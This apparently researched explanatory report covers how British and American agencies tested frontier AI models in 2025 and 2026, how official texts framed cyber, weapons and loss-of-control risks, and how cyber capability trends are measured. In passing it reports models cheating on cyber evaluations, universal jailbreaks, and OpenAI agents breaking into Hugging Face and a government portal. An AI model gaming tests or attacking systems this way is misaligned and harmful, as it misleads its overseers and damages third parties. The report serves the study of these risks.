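# Frontier AI risk and national security: how governments assessed powerful models in 2025 and 2026

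## What is a government assessment of a frontier AI model, and who makes it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A government assessment of one is an official finding about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, or what danger it poses to national security. In November 2023, Britain set up a body to test such models, and the United States soon followed. Officials wanted their own evidence because the abilities that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a network or grow a dangerous pathogen.

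The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the testing that the public hears about. Both have changed their names since the start of 2025, and the American institute changed its name again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. Most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

### Basic terms

Models don't stay at the frontier for long. OpenAI's o1 was a frontier model in December 2024, when UK AISI and its American counterpart tested it together, but by late 2026 it was several generations behind.

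An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, evaluators might ask a model a few hundred chemistry questions and compare its score with that of chemists with doctorates, or check whether it deletes a file it was told to leave alone.

Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for ransomware, run a separate program that scans answers for instructions on growing a pathogen, and give only vetted security teams access to its strongest version. A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards. A crude example is a request for the forbidden instructions as dialogue in a play.

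Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. Suppose one group of novices attempts a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and another group has the search engine and a chatbot. The gap between their success rates is the chatbot's uplift. Measuring it is slow and expensive because it takes human volunteers as well as a model. The official method is still a draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on November 24 and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

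An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and promised to release the weights by July 27. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

### Measurements, threat judgements and policy statements

Official documents about frontier models contain three kinds of statement that readers easily run together.

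A measurement is a record of what a model did in a test. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that "Kimi K3 achieves a score of 32%" on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24%. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks that Carnegie Mellon University built from recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each task gives the model a known flaw, and the score depends on how far the model gets towards a working attack. Anyone with the benchmark and the model can rerun the test to check the result. It does not show who would use Kimi K3 for an attack, or against whom.

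A threat judgement is a forecast of what criminals or hostile states are likely to do with a model and how much harm would follow. On December 2, 2026, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-defence agency issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies expect AI capabilities "to come into widespread use, including by cybercriminals and US adversaries". They also concluded that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They did not name the affected systems, so outsiders have to take both judgements on trust.

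A policy statement sets out what a government wants. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, contains a standard example: "It is the policy of the United States to promote AI innovation and security". The rest of the sentence lists the means, such as working with companies to harden information systems. Evidence can help show whether this policy is a good one, but no test could show the statement to be false.

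Treating a measurement as a threat judgement without arguing for that step can mislead readers. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI inferred that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a first foothold. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained a route in that its designers had deliberately created. Without those qualifications, the finding becomes "Chinese model can hack companies by itself", which one success in ten against an undefended network does not support. Official publications can also overstate findings. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states in a heading that models far surpass PhD-level expertise in chemistry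 and biology, but the text under it makes that claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up".

### How testers get access

Evaluators need access to a model, which developers in both countries give voluntarily. The clearest public account of this access dates from May 5, 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff can evaluate models before and after public release, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified facilities. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five major developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release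 access to AI models*. Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI the same day.

A few weeks earlier, CAISI had listed the benefits of such deals in a slide deck for a NIST advisory committee (NIST, 2026). They include "privileged access" before and after release, confidential sharing of results so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because those terms normally forbid jailbreaking the model and probing it for weaknesses.

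CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. All of these evaluations predate the three new agreements. The count measures only activity. The announcement does not list the models, separate tests done before release from those done after, or indicate whether any result changed a product. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though the reviews could affect how and when new models came out.

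### What the testers do

Question sets are the least expensive test. UK AISI wrote two private ones, in biology and chemistry, covering general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. For comparison, it gave the same questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. UK AISI acknowledges that a model that answers questions well may still be a poor guide in the laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and diagnose failed experiments. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline in early 2026, CAISI described consistent practices for automated question sets as "only beginning to emerge".

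Hacking exercises come closer to real work. UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from apprentice to expert. Models completed 9% of the apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. The most elaborate exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the end, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure a model's work. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

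Testers then have to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a shortcut. Scores can also be too low. The institute found that raising the cap on computing power changes the measured ability, so a result depends on the cap as well as the model.

Assessors ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which the public will never use, mainly because refusal and inability produce the same score. A model that refuses to write an attack program gets a zero, and so does a model that cannot write one. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI therefore switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models.

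Another reason to test models without their safeguards is that safeguards fail. By December 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Some safeguards have improved. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold. But a government planning for a determined attacker, or for a thief who copies the weights, has to know what a model can do without safeguards. The published score therefore describes a product that ordinary customers cannot buy. The 28.5-step result comes from American models with protections off, and finding out how far a criminal would get with the public versions requires a separate test.

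Results go to the developer and to other agencies, and only some reach the public. For its first two years, UK AISI shared its findings mainly within government and with the companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the results help companies make release decisions and also go to national security partners. CAISI published some of its evaluations but had stopped doing so by November 2026.

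### The American bodies

CAISI is the developers' main point of contact with the US government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements, guidelines and unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that the centre has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could bring political influence on the findings, while others think it might bring the centre more money and standing.

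CAISI gets expertise it lacks from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members, which included the Pentagon, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The taskforce matters most for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where most people able to judge a model's answers work in government. It designs tests, runs joint exercises and passes findings to agencies that can use them, but it has no regulatory power.

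The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, makes the one formal classification in the American system. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The government shares the assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label or see the benchmark behind it (Breaking Defense, 2026). His objection seems right on the text of the order. The label does not block a model's release, however, because the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance beforehand. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director said that it wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta,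 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), but the order gives the NSA no means of enforcing this. The Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and it offers tools and advice to hospitals, banks and utilities. Its position in the testing system has been weaker than one would expect from its job. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in late April 2026 CISA could not use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was holding back because of its hacking ability, although the NSA and CAISI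 could.

The National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The office provides threat judgements and policy statements, and relies on other agencies for measurements. Sean Cairncross, who holds the post, said in August 2026 that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI. The same day, the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

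The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can compel companies to act, while CAISI cannot. It doesn't test models, but it can require a licence before a company sends a listed technology abroad. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 leaves export controls unchanged and that a covered frontier model is a strong candidate for them. If that is correct, labelling a model as covered could lead to obligations under trade law, even though the label carries none under the order.

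The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the office typically produces threat assessments, including a yearly public one on threats to the country. The order does not name a role for the director in deciding which models are covered. A separate presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 assigns the director, the NSA, and the defence and energy secretaries to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI from attack.

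### The British bodies

UK AISI does much of the work that the US divides between CAISI and the TRAINS agencies. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Besides weapons and hacking, it studies emotional reliance on chatbots, political persuasion and the abilities a model would need to escape human control. Its access to models also depends on the developers' consent, and it cannot veto a release.

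The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises Britain on cyber defence. It publishes threat judgements and guidance, and works with UK AISI on how defenders can use frontier models. It does not license models. Britain leaves AI to existing regulators, who oversee its use in particular settings, so a worrying test result has no automatic legal consequence. The British and American institutes have had an agreement since April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, and the Kimi K3 assessment was one result.

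## How have governments described the risk since January 2025?

Government testers mostly look for the dangers that officials have asked them to look for, so the wording of official texts has practical effects. In each text, officials frame the risk by choosing which danger to name, whom to blame for it and what remedy to offer. Trump's Executive Order 14409, for example, calls for a benchmark of hacking ability and doesn't mention biology, so a model that could design a dangerous pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks would fall outside the "covered frontier model" label.

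Five dangers come up often enough to compare across texts: cyberattacks, weapons (mostly biological and chemical), the actions of rival states, loss of control and falling behind. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways that people cannot readily stop. Falling behind means another country building better AI first. American texts since January 2025 have stressed this last danger most, but its remedy is to build faster, which conflicts with reducing the other four.

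### American texts from January 2025 to June 2026

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of a potentially dangerous model included models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, help with hacking, or evade human control through deception.

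None of these appears in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the order Trump signed on January 23, 2025. Trump objected to "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems and to policies that hindered innovation. The order's stated aim was to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance", and national security was the last of the three reasons listed for doing so. Officials were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim, and write an action plan within 180 days. The order doesn't deny that AI can be dangerous, but the only danger it gave agencies to work on was the loss of America's lead.

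The US government named specific dangers again in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and that it would also look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick's list did not include evasion of human control, which had been in Biden's definition.

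The word "demonstrable" limits the list. Testers can show that a model finds software flaws or answers questions about toxins, but in mid-2025 most of the evidence on loss of control came from contrived laboratory scenarios. That gave Lutnick a reason to leave loss of control off the list. The same standard implies that the list should grow as the evidence does.

Lutnick proposed voluntary testing and promised to otherwise leave companies alone. CIO Dive quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and his promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also said that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), of Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" and saw the emphasis moving from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie's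 *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported a more favorable view from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. There is some support for both readings, since CAISI kept testing American models with their developers' consent, as its predecessor had done, but its official list of subjects was shorter.

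*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, appeared in July and opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It also contains the fullest American list of dangers from the period. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It gives a strategic reason for testing American models, which is that their dangers are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The White House wanted CAISI to lead these tests. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

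The White House's AI Action Plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in its section on research. There, the White House conceded that developers don't fully understand how their models work, which makes the models hard to use in defence or anywhere else where lives are at stake. So it treated unpredictability as an obstacle to adoption, and proposed research on how models work and how to control them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists this research among the plan's priorities in its summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*.

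The administration's web page for the *AI Action Plan* lists testing under diplomacy and security, alongside export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The same passage warns against adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment". In this context, an evaluation shows the government how strong American models are and what a rival would gain by copying them. The list doesn't mention whether the models are safe for their buyers.

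In December 2025 the administration returned to its January theme of American leadership in AI. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins with the claim that this leadership promotes security "and dominance across many domains". This time the administration saw state regulation as the obstacle, and Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

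The tone changed with Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. Its purpose clause still praises the industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", but the next paragraph states that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that require coordinated action across government. Trump's orders of January and December 2025 contained no similar statement. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued global leadership.

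The order describes two specific dangers, attacks on American networks and theft of American technology by adversaries. To address the first, it gave civilian and military agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of their systems, and gave the Treasury the same time to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Review of new models before release is voluntary. The order does not mention loss of control or weapons, although the Action Plan had discussed weapons at length eleven months earlier.

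Section 4 of the order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". It treats the agent as a tool and the person using it as the offender. The order does not cover an agent that breaks into a system without being told to. The next month, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

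Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, interprets the June 2 order and a memorandum on military use that followed within days as a turn towards caution. Klare gives three causes: rogue behaviour by advanced models, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, and the discovery that Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in code. The order clearly reflects the third cause, and the memorandum deals with the dispute. Rogue behaviour may well have worried officials in private, but they did not write it into the order. The wording alone supports the claim that the administration grew more cautious about hacking, but not the broader claim that it grew more cautious about AI in general.

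### The autumn of 2026

By September, the argument about loss of control had reached the president. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and feared that a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down.

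Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. He said "We can put guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and added that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to an AP report that WSVN carried as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar line but put more weight on guardrails. He wanted "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", provided that the US kept its edge over China.

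On September 14, Trump went much further. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes a post in which he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". In another post, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, to say that robots would not be taking over. These remarks were about loss of control. They did not address the June order's claims about hacking, which Trump's officials continued to repeat.

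Two weeks later, Trump issued the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29 that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. Older documents and existing contracts can stay as they are, and the order cannot change statutes. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", so in a federal report it covers everything the old term did, including ordinary software. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

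The order doesn't mention any danger. Its purpose section is about creativity, science, medicine and "limitless opportunities". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's reason for the change: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times interpreted the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image and cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. If that was the aim, the word was an odd choice, because in the research literature "superintelligence" usually means a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, and concerns about loss of control are largely about such systems. Readers of federal documents now have to work out whether each use of the term refers to that hypothetical system or to existing products such as chatbots.

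Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an AP report in Fortune, Clayton leads the group, which also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Its declared purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and to protect the interests of Americans.

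The group's charter is more concrete. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other incidents and recommend better ways to respond under existing powers. Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's proper role, so the report should arrive around the beginning of February 2027. The charter also warns against overregulation. After the first meeting, on October 16, Clayton described committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The president's council of science advisers, under David Sacks, is to run a separate study of risk. Any of these could cover loss of control, since a rogue agent is a kind of incident, but no published description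 of the group's work mentions it. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, an opinion piece, calls responding to "SI-enabled threats" a fine starting place and argues that the remit should extend to people whose jobs AI disrupts.

### "The risk of not being first is high"

Clayton has given the fullest official argument for putting leadership ahead of restraint. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, reprints its core from the Wall Street Journal: "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He added that being first would make the government better able to deal with those risks.

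The argument has two premises. The first is that rivals will keep building whatever the United States does. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises a CNBC interview on September 30 in which Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would develop the technology while America backed away. After the October meeting, the rivals named were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second premise is that the leading country encounters each danger early, in a model it controls, and has time to prepare before an adversary has the same capability. If both are true, slowing down leaves Americans facing the same dangers with less warning.

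The case for keeping a lead in AI is fairly strong for cyberattacks. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview gave the NSA and other selected users a head start, which would have been impossible if a Chinese company had built the model and published its weights. It is less clear how much time a lead provides. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, who thought China might be closer to its own Mythos than many in Washington hoped. Theft can shorten the lead further. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had charged with hiding a recording device in a company conference room. Clayton did not call the case state-sponsored.

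Clayton's argument is weakest on loss of control. Clayton reasons about what adversaries would do with a powerful system, but a lead over them is no protection if the leading laboratory loses control of its own. Racing could make that more likely by leaving less time for testing. Altman had made this point in September, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and had asked for government help with international coordination. Such coordination also matters to Clayton's first premise, because whether rivals would slow down depends partly on whether anyone negotiates with them. On September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing the technology.

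Clayton responds to safety concerns by arguing that a government can promote an industry and its safety together, as the United States did with aviation and as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, does with capital markets. Clayton also argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with harms from AI. But both comparisons point towards more regulation than Clayton wants. Federal authorities have certified aircraft and licensed pilots since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and companies generally have to register their shares before selling them to the public. Executive Order 14409 authorises no comparable requirements for AI models.

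In November 2026, days after Democrats won the midterm elections, President Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks of AI were manageable. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," on the condition that they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Russian-language outlet The Insider adds that Trump thought the Justice Department could handle the risks, and that he told a story about officials threatening an unnamed AI executive with prison until the executive changed course. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes Trump as saying that China has no restrictions of its own. This is wrong, because since 2023 China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

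On November 19, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which need careful management. News outlets quote his next sentence differently. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, he opposes "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) both have "globalist regulation". An objection to "globalist" rules could leave room for strict American ones, but in both versions Trump also rejects anything to control or stifle the technology, which leaves little room for them.

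The condition that no safeguard should cause the United States to lose its lead stayed the same from September to November. The dates only weakly support reading these months as a change of mind from "hoax" to "guardrails" and back, because Trump had mentioned guardrails in Ireland the day before the "hoax" post.

### Britain: from Safety to Security

Britain renamed its institute before the United States did, and said more about what the change meant. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's declaration.

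The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office. Kyle presented this as a sharper focus and said that the institute's work would not change. Critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, who was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the institute's remit, because biased systems already harm people in decisions about benefits, policing, and other matters.

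Both sides had a point about the subjects they cared about. Britain's February announcement left out both bias and loss of control. The institute dropped bias from its programme but continued to study loss of control.

By December 2025 ministers were talking less about criminals and more about measurement. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* contrasts evidence with speculation several times, though AI minister Kanishka Narayan still promised to keep "trust and safety front and centre". The release also returns cautiously to loss of control. It mentions "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy", but only in controlled experiments, and states that no model behaved harmfully or spontaneously in the institute's tests. It warns that the results neither predict nor assess real-world risk, a kind of caveat that American officials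 have rarely attached to their own statements. The release offers no threat judgement, so ministers would have to get one elsewhere.

### The European, Chinese and international lists

Three other documents help show which American choices are unusual. The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people or of important decision-makers. Companies that sign must assess all four, look for others, and decide before release how much risk they will accept. Unlike the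 June 2026 order, which puts responsibility on hackers and foreign thieves, the code puts it on developers.

A national standards committee on cybersecurity issued China's AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework is nonbinding guidance. It sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself or from its use, and includes cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about weapons, and harmful content. It also covers loss of control. The 2024 edition describes AI systems that might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control, and the revision added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. The framework also lists the risk that other countries will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software, a passage aimed at the United States without naming it.

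The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. Its list of risks is the longest of the three. Malicious use includes criminal content (such as scams), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, while malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. The third category covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

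All three lists include cyberattacks and weapons, as did Lutnick's in 2025. All three also include loss of control, which no American presidential order since January 2025 has listed as a danger. The lists differ on how likely loss of control is and how soon it might happen. American officials can reply that their texts assign work to agencies rather than survey everything that might go wrong, and that a short list gets more done. That is a fair defense of the June 2 order, which gave agencies concrete tasks with deadlines. It is a weaker defense of the October charter, which calls for a general assessment of risk and came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal.

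### Dangers named in each text

"Partly" marks a text that touches on a danger without listing it as one.

| Text | Cyberattack | Weapons | Foreign rivals | Loss of control | Falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, January 2025 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| UK institute's renaming, February 2025 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| US statement on CAISI, June 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
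| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| China's framework, 2024 and 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| UK press release, December 2025 | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
| US order, June 2, 2026 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
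| US renaming order, September 29, 2026 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Super Intelligence Force, charter and Clayton's remarks, October 2026 | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |

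## What evidence do governments have that AI makes cyberattacks easier?

Governments have evidence from tests in which models attack computers the testers own, and from reports of attacks on real organisations. The tests show that models' ability to hack without human help has risen very fast. The reports show that criminals have begun to use AI tools, so far mostly against weaknesses the victims could have fixed.

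A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system, such as a program that fails to check its input. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. Software makers normally issue a fix once they learn of a vulnerability, and a flaw that has no fix yet is called a zero-day. Known flaws stay dangerous for a long time because many owners are slow to install the fixes. A serious intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to find a way in, collect passwords, move between machines and avoid notice. A model that is good at one of these stages may be poor at another.

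### What UK AISI had measured by the end of 2025

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute did not name the models or their developers. Its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date. The report also covers chemistry and biology, where models had outperformed people with doctorates on certain questions, but its hacking results show most clearly how the institute translates test scores into levels of human skill.

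Most of the institute's hacking tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which testers hide a short piece of text in a system and the model can reach it only by finding and exploiting a weakness. Each model normally tries each task ten times. The institute calculates a success rate for each task, then averages those rates across tasks.

The institute grades these tasks on four levels of human experience. The lowest suits a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for at least ten. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. The levels are rough, though. The *Trends Report* summary equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience, while the glossary gives one to three years.

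The scores probably understated what the models could do. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and raised the model's score by nearly ten percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same success rate. An attacker with enough time could make similar improvements.

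Models did much worse when they had to string several steps together. In one simulated network, or cyber range, the institute published results for the first three of nine flags. Models found the easiest of these increasingly often but rarely found the other two. At the end of 2025 it was fair to say that the best models had some expert skills and could not yet carry out a long attack reliably, though this was out of date within four months.

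### How the institute calculates a doubling time

The most quoted figure in the *Trends Report* is that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling about every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method and revises the figure.

The institute gives every task a length. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. For each model it then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds a given share of the time, 50% in some calculations and 80% in others. This is the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Finally the institute takes the leading models in order of release and fits an exponential curve:

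h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the starting time horizon, t is the number of months since the start, and d is the doubling time in months. If d is 8, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 the institute estimated d at 4.7 for the period since late 2024, which gives a factor of nearly 6 in a year.

The chart behind the eight-month estimate begins in 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from looking only at the recent, faster period. The newer estimate depends little on which models are included, since leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

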